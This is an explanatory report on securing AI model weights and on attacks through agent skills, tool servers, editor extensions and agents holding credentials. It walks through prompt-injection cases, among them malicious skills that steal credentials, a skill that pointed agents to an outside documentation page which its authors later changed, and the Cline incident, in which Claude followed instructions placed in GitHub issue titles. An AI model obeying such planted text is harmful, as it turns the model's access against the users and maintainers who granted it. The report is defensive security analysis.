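The protected areas have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Computers give off faint radio signals that a well-equipped spy might pick up and decode, so the draft requires the enclaves' shielded racks to weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

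An isolated network still needs packages, code and training data from outside. All of it would first enter a separate staging area, where automated tools would screen it and people would review what the tools flag. According to the draft, current tools cannot reliably detect malicious content from a sophisticated attacker. A poisoned dataset might therefore still enter the network, even though the isolation makes it much harder to get weights out.

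### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Encryption protects stored weights, but a chip has to decrypt them before using them. An administrator or intruder with full control of an ordinary server may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read.

In the version that Thiergart and colleagues want, the AI chip protects itself from the server that hosts it:

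1. The chip starts only with software that its manufacturer has signed, and records what it started.
2. It signs that record with a key built into it at the factory.
3. The system holding the weights checks the record and sends the weights only to a genuine chip with approved software.
4. The chip blocks the server's access to its memory, then decrypts the weights.
5. It encrypts everything again before the server can read it, and also encrypts data it sends to other chips.

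Current chips provide only part of this protection. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, relies on a protected area in the server's main processor. Commercial designs also generally aren't meant to stop physical attacks on the chip. Manufacturers need years to add such features, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest, which ties a model's weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of statements from real chips. The demonstration therefore doesn't yet show that the method would work on a real server.

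### How a bandwidth limit protects large models

Every control described so far could fail if an attacker finds a flaw or recruits the right people. The draft therefore adds a limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so an intruder who controls all the software still cannot raise it.

The protection comes from the size of the file:

time = size / rate

Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. At 1 megabit a second it takes about 93 days, which gives the company much more time to notice the transfer. The table compares this with a smaller model that the five-person team might use, which has 7 billion weights at two bytes each. It also includes a billion words of text, at about six bytes a word.

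| Outbound limit | One-terabyte model | 14-gigabyte model | A billion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 19 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 3 hours | 80 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 31 hours | 13 hours |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 2.5 years | 13 days | 6 days |

The draft gives no figure for the limit. A company could choose one by deciding the minimum time a theft should take. If copying one terabyte must take at least a year, the limit can be no higher than about 0.25 megabits a second.

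These times assume that the thief takes the whole file and has the connection to themselves. Storing each weight with a quarter of the bits reduces the time to 23 days at 1 megabit a second, but makes the copied model somewhat worse. If legitimate traffic takes up nine tenths of the connection, stealing the full terabyte through the remaining tenth takes two and a half years. The draft also calls for monitoring, including checks for data hidden in ordinary-looking output.

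Thiergart and colleagues state that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. It would do little to protect the team's 14-gigabyte model. If the team had trained a small LoRA adapter instead of changing all the weights, a thief who already had the public base model could copy the adapter in minutes.

A connection of one megabit a second can carry about 20,000 words of plain text a second, which is enough for many researchers but not for a popular public service. A million people receiving ten words a second each would need 480 megabits a second, and at that rate an attacker could copy out a terabyte of weights in less than five hours.

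The draft avoids this problem by forbidding all outside connections, on the assumption that such a model would earn more through internal research than from customers. RAND, by contrast, had assumed that frontier models need to be available online nearly all the time. A company could not sell access to its best model and also meet the draft's current requirements for that model.

Companies can also reduce what has to leave the enclave. A system inside it could remove the model's written reasoning from each answer, or combine many results into a summary. The strongest model could write only a plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside the enclave would carry it out.

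### What the limit costs in training

The largest training runs use many thousands of chips, and some developers want to spread these runs over several sites because one site may not have enough electricity. The chips regularly exchange gradients, the calculated corrections to the weights. A full set of gradients has roughly as many numbers as the model has weights, so a single exchange for a one-terabyte model could take three months at 1 megabit a second.

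The draft does not allow a direct network connection between enclaves, and transfers above the limit have to be carried on encrypted drives. The main problem is the delay, because chips in an ordinary training run may exchange gradients every few seconds. The amount of data is less of a problem, since a one-terabyte drive delivered once a day averages 93 megabits a second.

Thiergart and colleagues mention one speculative way around this, a form of reinforcement learning in which sites work separately and combine their results once a day by courier. They accept that the rule may make training over several sites infeasible, and would consider changing it if someone showed that long-distance connections are safe from state attackers. For connections elsewhere in the isolated network, the draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose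 the traffic.

### Where the laboratories stand

No frontier developer appears to have reached SL5. The SL5 Task Force's undated page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, puts current best practice below that level and predicts that companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it. The task force exists to promote SL5, but it works with the companies' own security staff. The draft thanks security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but notes that this doesn't imply their endorsement.

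The companies' own accounts are consistent with that estimate:

- **Anthropic** tightened its protection of weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It reported more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for access to weights and early limits on outbound bandwidth. Its standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or the most sophisticated insiders.
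- **OpenAI** described its research systems in June 2024. Access to sensitive resources such as weights expired after a set time and could require more than one person's approval, and the network blocked outbound traffic by default. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 ties stronger security to more dangerous capabilities.
- **Google DeepMind** used RAND's levels directly in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, with higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. It presented these levels as recommendations for the whole field, because one company's security achieves less if its competitors leak similar models.

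These accounts are more than a year old, and outsiders can't check them. RAND accepts that companies have good reasons to keep some details of their defences private, since publishing them could help attackers. A company can use RAND's levels to state how much protection it has without explaining how that protection works, but someone independent would still have to confirm the claim.

### Legal duties

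The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the hardware that runs them. The code of practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, does not require SL5. Signatories commit to stating which attackers they intend to withstand, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. They also commit to keeping a register of the places that hold unreleased weights, encrypting those weights, and limiting who and what can access them.

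California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The developers choose the level of protection. The law also requires them to report critical safety incidents, but weight theft counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. Under that provision, a developer would therefore not have to report that a spy had stolen its weights and used them without hurting anyone.

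Illinois has gone a little further. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, a state law signed on 6 July 2026 requires large frontier developers to adopt safeguards to protect their weights from theft, tampering and unauthorised access. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What insiders and outsiders have taken

Most publicly known access failures at AI companies since 2024 have not involved weights. In April 2026, for example, people Anthropic had not approved used a contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected organisations. They could send the model prompts and receive answers, but the weights stayed on the provider's servers, so Anthropic could still cut them off. Giving each named person at a contractor separate credentials that work only from approved machines would make this kind of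 sharing harder.

On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI security team found a recording device while sweeping a conference room where executives discussed confidential research and plans. Forlini (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that someone had plugged it into the back of a television and hidden it with toilet paper. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on OpenAI's platform for agents who was accused of planting the device, and the company dismissed him.

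According to the criminal complaint, cameras recorded Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter it (ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026)). The room had no camera at the time, but OpenAI then installed one. After the company had removed the device, the new camera allegedly recorded him looking behind the television on about 5 October. The FBI also alleges that he left a bag containing a similar device in another room.

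Forlini treats the October visit as a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI told her that it had put him on leave, suspended his network access and restricted his access to parts of the office, but did not say on which day. It was also coordinating the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. The restrictions may therefore have failed, or they may just not have been complete yet.

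OpenAI said on 13 October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Forlini reports that neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of any leak. Alfozan is charged with illegally intercepting conversations, not with theft. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese news report.

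On 24 November a judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. His lawyer wrote in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume the investigation is over. They have since asked the court to revoke his release because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

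If the allegations are true, limits on who can read the weights would have made no difference. A lock that opened only for approved staff, or a camera in the room from the start, would have helped more. The sweep worked, since OpenAI believes the device had been there for only a few days.

Two earlier cases concern documents and other trade secrets. In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced an indictment accusing a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of moving confidential AI information from the company's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former researcher for allegedly taking trade secrets to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reports xAI's claim that he confessed in a handwritten note but had changed the password to an account that held the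 files. In both cases the alleged thief already had permission to read at least some of the material, so the companies would have needed a control that detected or blocked its transfer to a personal account.

These cases don't show that weights are safe, because a company may not notice that someone has copied its weights, or may notice and not announce it.

### The cost of isolation to research

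A company that adopted the whole draft would work much more slowly. Its researchers, including those in remote offices, could use the isolated network only from a windowless, shielded room. They couldn't download a new package when they needed one, and every script would have to pass testing and be signed before it could access the weights. A competitor without these rules could try more ideas in the same time.

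RAND's observation about read access weakens this objection somewhat. Most staff need a model's answers, which they could get from the wider isolated network. The strictest rules apply only to work inside the enclaves, but that work includes research on how models work internally, some of which aims to make them safer. If every small experiment needs approval, researchers will probably run fewer of them.

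The task force proposes preparing now and applying the rules later, when a model is dangerous or valuable enough. This postpones the loss of speed, but a company still has to pay for shielded buildings and specially designed chips now. It also has to recognise about six months in advance when the rules will be needed. A thief who copies the weights before the rules take effect will still have them afterwards.

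### Copying a model without taking its weights

Someone who can use a model can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. A bandwidth limit does little to prevent this. At 1 megabit a second, copying one terabyte of weights takes 93 days, but sending out a billion words of answers takes only 13 hours. Developers have to rely on other measures, such as per-account limits and monitoring for unusual patterns of questions. Removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, which the draft suggests as a way to save bandwidth, would also give an imitator less to learn from.

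Distillation usually produces a weaker model than the original and requires computing power and a good base model, whereas someone who steals the weights has the original immediately.

A more serious weakness in the case for securing weights is that the methods used to train them can also leak. RAND chose to focus on weights partly because they are easier to protect than methods. A model's design contains much less information than its weights, so an engineer can memorize it, and many more employees need to know it. A state with plenty of chips could use stolen methods to train a comparable model, and then the next one.

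The benefit of securing weights therefore depends on the attacker. A criminal group can't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so stolen methods are of limited use to it without the weights. For a rival state or a large company, the methods may be worth more than any single model. The draft lists research secrets among the assets to protect, and its rules for buildings depend on whether a company wants to prevent the theft of only weights and keys or of methods too. Protecting methods as strictly as weights would mean applying the same physical security to many more people and many of their conversations.

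## Skills, tool servers and editor extensions

An agent's add-ons usually run on developers' own machines, outside the protections a company puts around its weights. Suppose someone on the five-person team wants the coding agent to fill in PDF forms. She can install a skill that explains the task, connect a tool server that does it, or add an extension to her code editor. Each takes about a minute to install and may then be able to read any file she can.

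### How each add-on reaches an agent

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) traces a skill from its author to the agent that uses it and compares skills with tool servers. The table draws on that paper and adds editor extensions.

| | Skill | Tool server | Editor extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes it | Anyone, on a marketplace or a code host | Anyone, often straight from a source repository | Anyone with a publishing token for the extension registry |
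| What the marketplace checks | Automated scans at most; the major marketplaces require no security review | The GitHub account or domain in the server's name, in the official registry | That the uploader has a valid token |
| What the user approves | The installation, once | The connection; some agents also ask before each action | The installation, once |
| What it may then do | Direct the agent to do anything the agent can do | Run with the user's access, if it is on the user's machine | Run code with the editor's access |
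| How updates arrive | New files replace the old ones under the original approval | As a new package, or as a change on a remote server | Automatically by default in Cursor |

Marketplaces could check more than they do. OpenAI reviewed every ChatGPT plugin, an earlier kind of add-on, with automated and human checks before users could install it. A plugin ran on its provider's servers and could perform only the operations it had listed. But writing one required programming, few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI closed the system in April 2024. By contrast, anyone who can write clear instructions can make a skill, a format Anthropic introduced in October 2025.

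An agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it reads the name and description of every installed skill. When a request seems to match a description, it reads that skill's full instructions, then opens any other files and runs any scripts they mention. The description therefore enters every session, even if nobody ever uses the skill. A reviewer who skims it to focus on the instructions may miss text that the agent reads more often than the instructions themselves.

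An agent that runs a skill's script sees the script's output but not its code. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated a skill presented as an image-to-GIF converter. Its script installed ransomware while returning normal results to the agent.

### What one approval allows

Li and colleagues distinguish the actions that a skill declares (*D*) from all the actions that the agent can take (*A*). The user approves the skill after reading about *D*, but the skill can then take any action in *A*. For the GIF converter, the undeclared actions included encrypting the user's files.

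The approval of a skill has no end date and is tied to the skill's name rather than its contents, so an attacker who later changes the instructions doesn't need a new approval. Removing the skill may not end the problem, because a skill can add text to the standing instruction files that agents read at startup, and the agent can't identify which lines came from its user.

An agent's activity records may show little of what it did. In February 2026 the security company Mitiga published a skill on the marketplace skills.sh that posed as a testing tool. Over four interactions with the user, the skill copied a project's entire source code to an outside server and left the audit log empty.

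Tool servers have a somewhat clearer boundary than skills, because an agent calls a server's named operations with defined inputs, whereas a skill is free text. But whoever controls the server can rewrite the descriptions of those operations after a user has approved the server. In February 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed a flaw in Claude Code that let a repository's settings file automatically approve all of the repository's tool servers. Anthropic has fixed it.

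### Why plain-language instructions escape scanners

A scanner for ordinary malware looks for known bad files or suspicious code. A malicious skill may contain neither, because the agent can do the harm itself by following an English sentence. Databases avoid a similar problem by receiving a command and its data separately, so they never run the data as a command. Skills lack this separation because the skill author's instructions and the text the agent reads while working all reach the model as language.

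A skill's harmful behavior may also be split across several files. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that appears to diagnose connection problems. Its instructions direct the agent to bundle diagnostic files, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each step would be normal in a genuine support tool, so a scanner that examines one file at a time may find nothing wrong.

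Harmless skills, like malicious ones, install programs, read credentials and tell the agent how to behave, so a scanner has to determine whether an action fits the skill's stated purpose. A short description gives the scanner little to compare the action with.

A skill can pass a scan and become harmful later if it sends agents to instructions hosted elsewhere. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security submitted a skill to a community repository, whose maintainers reviewed and accepted it. The skill told agents to consult a documentation page that the researchers controlled. Every scanner the researchers tried cleared it. After the skill had gained users, they changed the page, which gave them control of more than 26,000 agents. They also examined 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 relied on outside instructions that someone could change in the same way.

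### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the main marketplace for skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In late January 2026, the security company Koi began auditing ClawHub and found a campaign of malicious skills, which it named ClawHavoc. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts. The malicious skills stole model keys, login keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. At the time, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill.

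Counts of malicious skills range from dozens to more than a thousand. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports Koi's figures as well as its own, and *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the security company Snyk as well as its own.

| Who counted | What they examined | How they decided | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 ClawHub skills, then more as the marketplace grew | Security audit | 341, later 824 |
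| Antiy, a security company | ClawHub, up to 5 February 2026 | Traced skills to twelve publisher accounts | At least 1,184 |
| Snyk | 3,984 ClawHub skills | Counted only confirmed malicious payloads | 76 |
| Guo and colleagues | Skills named in public reports, other skills by the same authors, and deleted versions | Two researchers reviewed each skill | 703 |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 skills from seven registries | A detector flagged 620, and people reviewed them | 400 |
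| Koc and colleagues | The latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills on 31 May 2026 | A language model gave each a verdict | 206 |

Much of the variation comes from when and where researchers looked. Koc and colleagues examined only the versions that were public on one day, whereas Guo and colleagues recovered skills that ClawHub had already removed. Definitions of "malicious" also differ. ClawHub's automated review labelled one skill malicious because it promoted ways around websites' bot checks, although the skill might not harm the person who installs it.

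Even Snyk's figure differs between sources. Wang and colleagues credit the company with finding 1,467 malicious payloads on ClawHub, about 19 times the number that Guo and colleagues give. Guo and colleagues specify that theirs are confirmed, so the higher figure may include suspected problems.

A large count can also come from very few attackers. One account published 677 of the 1,184 skills Antiy counted, and two accounts published 81 per cent of the 703 counted by Guo and colleagues. None of these counts measures how many people lost data.

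The searches by Koc and by Wang both found about three malicious skills per thousand. They give a better rough estimate of how common malicious skills are than the early audits, which took place during a large campaign. The true share could be higher, because each search counted only what its tools recognised.

### Cloned skills that turned harmful later

In the summer of 2026, attackers copied existing skills on skills.sh, which belongs to the cloud company Vercel, and published them under similar names. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the clones did nothing harmful at first. Once the clones had a solid number of downloads, the attackers added instructions to collect login keys, cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and database passwords.

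Researchers at Zenity Labs, who uncovered the campaign, counted more than 1.7 million installations of one family of clones. Like package download counts, the figure is a total of installations, not people, and it may include installations of a harmless early version that were never updated. Zenity couldn't determine how many people the attack had affected.

The researchers found dozens of other skills that were malicious or dangerous, and hundreds of empty package names that someone seemed to be keeping for later attacks.

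The hosting platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of Zenity's report, according to Li and colleagues. But the installation instructions had been in seven places, and copies remained in other repositories and on users' machines. A skill is a folder that users copy, so a marketplace can't remove it from their machines, and they have to delete it themselves.

Reviewing the clones on the day they appeared would have found nothing. Users would have been safe if they had kept the version they reviewed, or if their agent had asked for approval again when the instructions changed.

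### How often scanners disagree

ClawHub now runs three scanners on each skill, and Koc and colleagues studied how often they agree:

- VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs and services that rate web addresses.
- A static scanner searches the skill's files for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords or commands that delete files.
- SkillSpector, from NVIDIA, uses rules and a language model to judge what the instructions would let an agent do.

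At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but 82 per cent of those were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged just 468. VirusTotal and the static scanner both flagged 586 skills, compared with about 343 expected by chance if their flags were unrelated.

A language model then considers the scanners' results alongside other evidence, such as where the skill came from, and gives a verdict. The table shows how often each scanner had flagged the skills in each group.

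| Verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static scanner | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

VirusTotal flagged most of the skills judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged most of those judged suspicious. According to Koc and colleagues, the results differ because antivirus programs recognise malware in the files that come with a skill, while SkillSpector checks for excessive powers and poor disclosure. A registry that relied only on SkillSpector to block skills would reject a third of the clean ones and let through 93 per cent of the malicious ones.

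The verdicts come from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so these percentages are not accuracy rates. The researchers present the verdicts as provisional and suggest that people review the disputed cases. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA or the OpenClaw Foundation and were studying their own organisations' tools.

### Detection rates on MalSkillBench

To measure accuracy, Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 skills known to be malicious, including the 703 real ones and 27 from existing tools' test files. They generated the other 3,214 by inserting known kinds of attack into ordinary skills. They ran each generated skill with a coding agent in a sandbox and kept it only if they could confirm the attack from system records or a language model's judgement. For comparison, they added 4,000 popular ClawHub skills that they assumed to be harmless.

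They tested nine products in twelve configurations. The table shows five of these.

| Scanner | Detected, of all 3,944 | Detected, of the 703 real skills | Wrongly flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | At least 92% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
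| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |

VirusTotal did very well on the real skills but poorly on the full set. Antivirus programs are good at recognising malware, and 86 per cent of the real skills told the user or agent to install malware disguised as a prerequisite. VirusTotal found 99 per cent of the real skills that delivered malware but only 9 per cent of those that stole credentials directly, so its score would probably fall if attackers changed their methods.

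Attacks written as instructions were harder for most scanners to detect than attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard found 99.2 per cent of the code attacks and 74.8 per cent of the instruction attacks. Cisco's scanner without a language model found 46.9 and 18.7 per cent, respectively. Sentry's scanner still found 97.6 per cent of the instruction attacks, although the benchmark's summary describes the best detector as collapsing on them.

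Instruction attacks were also harder to build reliably. Guo and colleagues could confirm 94.5 per cent of their code attacks but only 75.8 per cent of their instruction attacks. The lower figure includes cases in which the agent noticed the attack and refused, so it overstates how reliable the instruction attacks were.

Older tools didn't reliably distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones. GuardDog, which Datadog made to detect malicious packages, found 15 per cent of the malicious skills. DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, found nearly all of them but also flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

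The benchmark favours some scanners. ClawHub had already screened the 4,000 harmless skills, and its screening includes VirusTotal, which helps explain why VirusTotal wrongly flagged only four of them. The tests of AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner used GPT-5.4-mini, the same model used to judge whether the generated attacks had worked.

As with model files, false alarms would far outnumber correct alarms on a public marketplace. If malicious skills are as rare as Koc and colleagues' figures suggest, Sentry's scanner would raise nearly 80 false alarms for each malicious skill it found. Wang and colleagues' detector, which traces how data moves between a skill's files, did much better across seven registries. Reviewers confirmed 400 of its 620 alarms, though nobody knows how many malicious skills it missed.

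### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace of the code editor Cursor served malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor's *Security notice* puts the exposure between about 09:27 and 20:35 UTC, or roughly 11 hours. The notice initially named only version 2.1.313. Its Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, includes a correction from the next day that added version 2.1.312 and specified Windows and macOS. A developer who read only the original notice could have wrongly ruled out an infection.

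Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users received a malicious copy. Many of them may not have chosen to install anything that day, because Cursor updates extensions automatically by default (Owen, 2026, *What the Cursor Claude Code extension backdoor means*).

The attacker didn't need Anthropic's publishing account. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how one credential led to another:

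1. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the key.
2. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding agents' work from storage that Fireworks could only read. A few records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
3. Those credentials opened some of Cursor's internal tools, where the attacker found more.
4. One of the stolen credentials allowed the attacker to put files directly on the cache from which Cursor served extensions.

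Cursor normally takes its extensions from Open VSX, a public registry. The copy there stayed clean, so anyone who checked that listing or Anthropic's account would have seen nothing wrong. Removing credentials from the records before sharing them would have stopped the attack early. At the last step, the editor could have rejected the malicious copies by checking a signature from Anthropic or a hash obtained directly from Open VSX. A cooldown might not have helped, because a cache can serve a changed file under a version number that has been public for days.

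According to Cursor, the intrusion was discovered before the malicious release, but the company doesn't say when. If that order is right, Cursor was already replacing credentials when the attacker used one it had not yet replaced, much as Aqua had missed some of Trivy's credentials in March.

The extension sent the attacker details of each machine, added the attacker's login key and tried to open a lasting remote connection. According to Cursor, errors in the code and a lack of administrator rights stopped the attacker from logging in to most machines. The login key and background programs could remain after a user removed the extension, so Cursor published clean-up scripts and advised affected users to replace their credentials. It also replaced its own keys, rebuilt the marketplace and confirmed that all other extensions were authentic.

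The Eclipse Foundation confirmed in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that developers had accidentally exposed a small number of Open VSX publishing tokens in public repositories. According to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*, Koi found that Cursor and several other AI editors recommended extensions that existed in Microsoft's marketplace but not on Open VSX. An attacker could have registered the missing names on Open VSX, and the editors would then have recommended the attacker's extensions.

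### Controls and their limits

A marketplace could require publishers to prove their identity and sign their skills, which would make it harder to imitate a popular name as the ClawHavoc attackers did. Li and colleagues found no marketplace that ties publication to a verified identity, and signing on ClawHub was only a proposal when Koc and colleagues described it. Verification doesn't protect against someone who takes over a genuine account, and known authors can also publish risky skills. Koc and colleagues describe an OpenClaw maintainer's skill for controlling Roku devices that could accept commands through the messaging service Telegram without clear limits on who could send them.

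The team can protect itself from later changes to a reviewed skill by copying the skill into its own repository and recording the hash of every file. This would have kept out the harmful updates to the cloned skills. It wouldn't have stopped Air Security's test attack, in which only an outside web page changed, so the team should also copy any documentation that the skill relies on. Any packages that the skill's scripts install need a lockfile.

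An agent could also ask for approval again whenever a skill changes. Li and colleagues propose tying each approval to a hash of the skill's contents, but because a prompt for every update would be a nuisance, they suggest asking only after large changes. That may work for code, but adding one sentence to a skill's instructions can do more harm than rewriting the rest. Asking only when an update requests more permissions would also miss some attacks, because a skill that can already read files and use the network doesn't need new permissions to start stealing credentials.

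Such a rule also requires permissions that the software enforces. A skill can list the tools it needs, but the standard doesn't require agents to apply the list. Claude Code applies it, but Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents doesn't, according to Li and colleagues. A restriction that worked when a team reviewed a skill in Claude Code could therefore no longer apply when the team used the skill in an agent built with the toolkit. Enforced permissions would have limited the GIF converter, which had no reason to encrypt files. They would do less against a malicious email assistant, which needs permission to read and send messages to do its job.

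Isolation limits the damage when the other controls fail. The team can run each tool server in a container with access to only one folder and the network addresses it needs. This is difficult for tools that work with documents all over the machine. The server's descriptions can also still influence the agent, which runs outside the container and may have wider access through other tools. A malicious server could get the agent to read a file that the server itself can't open, so the team has to restrict the agent as well.

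## AI agents that hold credentials

A coding agent that fixes bugs must be given rights to read the repository, push a branch and install packages. It also reads bug reports, web pages and package descriptions written by strangers. Unlike an ordinary script with the same rights, which follows only its own code, the agent can change what it does next because of text it reads.

Security engineers call this weakness the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program with permissions that some of its users lack, and the problem arises when one of those users gets the program to use its permissions on their behalf. In the standard example, which is much older than language models, a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) has permission to write to a protected billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the output file, and the compiler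 overwrites it.

### An agent that sorts issues

Suppose the five-person team puts part of its coding agent in a public repository, where anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue to report a problem. The team adds a second agent that reads and labels each new issue. This agent runs in the build pipeline, and its token lets it change the code as well as the issues because nobody narrowed the default permissions.

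A stranger opens a GitHub issue that looks like a bug report but contains an instruction to edit the release script. If an AI agent follows the instruction, GitHub accepts the edit because the agent's token has write permission, even though it would reject the same edit from the stranger.

In principle, a service could avoid this by granting a request only if the agent and the person it acts for both have the permission:

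allowed = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions

If an agent could do only what everyone whose text it had read was permitted to do, a stranger's issue could never change the code. This rule is hard to apply to a language model, because an agent that has read an issue, two comments and a web page may be acting on text from four people, one of whom has no GitHub account. The permissions they all share might not even include adding a label. A more practical approach is to decide in advance what the agent may do after reading the least trustworthy text it will encounter, and to grant it only those permissions.

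The table applies five remedies to the issue-sorting agent.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own identity | Use of a developer's access to other repositories | Misuse of the agent's own access |
| A token that can only read code | Changes to code and workflow files with that token | Leaks of whatever the agent can read, and harm that needs no token |
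| Separate jobs for reading and writing | A stranger's text reaching the job with write permission | Wrong labels, and tampering through anything the jobs share |
| A person's approval for merging and publishing | A harmful change reaching users without anyone seeing it | Careless approval, and harm done before anyone is asked |
| Logs that tell agent from person | Blaming the wrong party after an incident | The incident itself |

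An agent that uses a developer's personal token can do whatever she can in every repository the token covers, and its commits appear under her name. If the agent has its own identity, the team can confine it to one repository and revoke its access without affecting hers. Its token should cover only the operations the job needs and expire when the job ends. GitHub's workflow tokens support both limits, and a workflow can let its token edit issues but only read code.

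The team separates reading from writing by using two jobs. The first runs the agent without write permission and returns one label from a list of eight. The second, which contains no language model, checks that the label is on the list and then applies it. The stranger's text can influence only which of the eight labels the second job receives, or three bits of information. If the first job returned free text and the second passed it to another agent, that text could include the stranger's instruction.

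Useful logs record which identity acted, which job it ran in and which issue it had just read. Without the last item, the team might know that the agent edited the release script but not which of several hundred issues caused the edit.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline, an open-source coding agent with 5 million installations, had an issue-sorting agent much like the team's. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and answered each new issue. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). The workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt and let Claude run commands on the runner. When Khan tested issue titles containing an instruction in a copy of the repository, Claude followed the instruction every time.

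Cline had already restricted the job's GitHub token, and the only secret the job could access directly was the Claude API key. But the job shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions, and that workflow held publishing tokens for npm and two extension marketplaces. An outsider could therefore get code into the publishing workflow by altering a file in the cache. Attackers later exploited the same weakness at TanStack.

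The nightly tokens could also publish production releases. Both marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to one extension, and the same publisher owned Cline's nightly and production extensions. npm can restrict a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release. Khan recommended a separate publisher and package for the nightly versions and no caches in release workflows. Khan also recommended limiting the issue-sorting agent to reading files and using a few GitHub commands, which would have stopped the attack at its first step.

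Khan reported the problem on 1 January and tried several more times to reach Cline. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow the same day and replaced its credentials. The next day an anonymous person messaged Khan claiming to have working credentials, and he told Cline. Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February an intruder used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

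The Cline release installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on users' machines. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the exposure lasted about eight hours. OpenClaw was installed by an added install script, and every other file matched the previous version, according to OSV's security advisory (2026). npm now skips such scripts by default.

Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), considered the impact low because OpenClaw, which the intruder chose to install, is not malicious and the script did not start OpenClaw's background service. The intruder could have used the same token to publish a credential stealer instead.

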